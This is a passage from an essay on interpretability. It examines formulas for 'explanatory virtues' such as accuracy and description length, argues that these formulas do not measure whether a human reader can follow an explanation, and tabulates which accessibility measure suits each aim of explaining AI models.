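Drawing on the philosophy of science, they propose a set of "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They give formulas for most of them, including these:

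Accuracy(*E*) = *P*(data used to form the explanation | *E*)

Fruitfulness(*E*) = *P*(new data | *E*)

Description length(*E*) = number of bits needed to state *E*, given background knowledge *B*

They also want explanations to be hard to vary, meaning that no small edit would increase this quantity:

log Accuracy(*E*) − complexity(*E*)

An exception improves an explanation only if the gain in accuracy outweighs the added complexity. This discourages researchers from keeping a bad explanation by adding an exception each time it fails.

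A program could calculate these quantities, but description length depends on the background knowledge *B*. The hotel in the earlier example charged extra on 106 dates in 2026. Identifying one day of the year takes about 8.5 bits, so listing all 106 would take about 900. If *B* includes the calendar and a vocabulary of 1,000 words that includes "weekends", then "weekends, New Year's Day and Christmas Day" takes about 27 bits, 10 for the word and 8.5 for the date of each holiday. If the vocabulary didn't include "weekends", the description would have to define it first.

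*B* therefore plays much the same role as a reader's knowledge. Researchers can choose *B* without consulting anyone, but if they base it on what an AI model knows, the shortest explanation may mean nothing to a person. Even if *B* matches a person's knowledge, a short explanation can be hard to follow, just as a compressed file is short but hard to read.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention the reader once, when they say that a good scientific explanation helps the listener comprehend something. But their formulas measure how well an explanation fits the evidence and how economical it is, not whether a listener has understood it. Researchers can therefore define a true and economical explanation without referring to a human reader, but they cannot define an accessible explanation that way.

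### The measure of accessibility that each position needs

Each of these aims requires different people to understand different things, so no single measure of accessibility suits them all.

| Aim | Who has to understand | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| People make informed decisions | The people who decide | How well they do their real task, including noticing faults, with and without the explanation |
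| Programs use formal explanations | People who rely on the guarantees and alarms | None for the explanation itself, but a test of what people think an alarm or its absence means |
| Methods succeed at concrete tasks | Nobody, unless people carry out the task | Success compared with a method that uses no explanation |
| People learn a model's concepts | The learners | Predictions about new cases, compared with those of people taught something unrelated |
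| A model explains itself in conversation | The person taking part | The same prediction test, on cases that the conversation didn't cover |

Formal explanations come closest to making accessibility unnecessary, but people could still misread their results. In ARC's camera example, a silent alarm would mean only that the model had predicted a face for the usual reason, and that prediction could still be wrong. A guard might think the silence meant that everyone was safe. Researchers could test whether guards understood the difference without showing them any of the explanation's 175 billion numbers.
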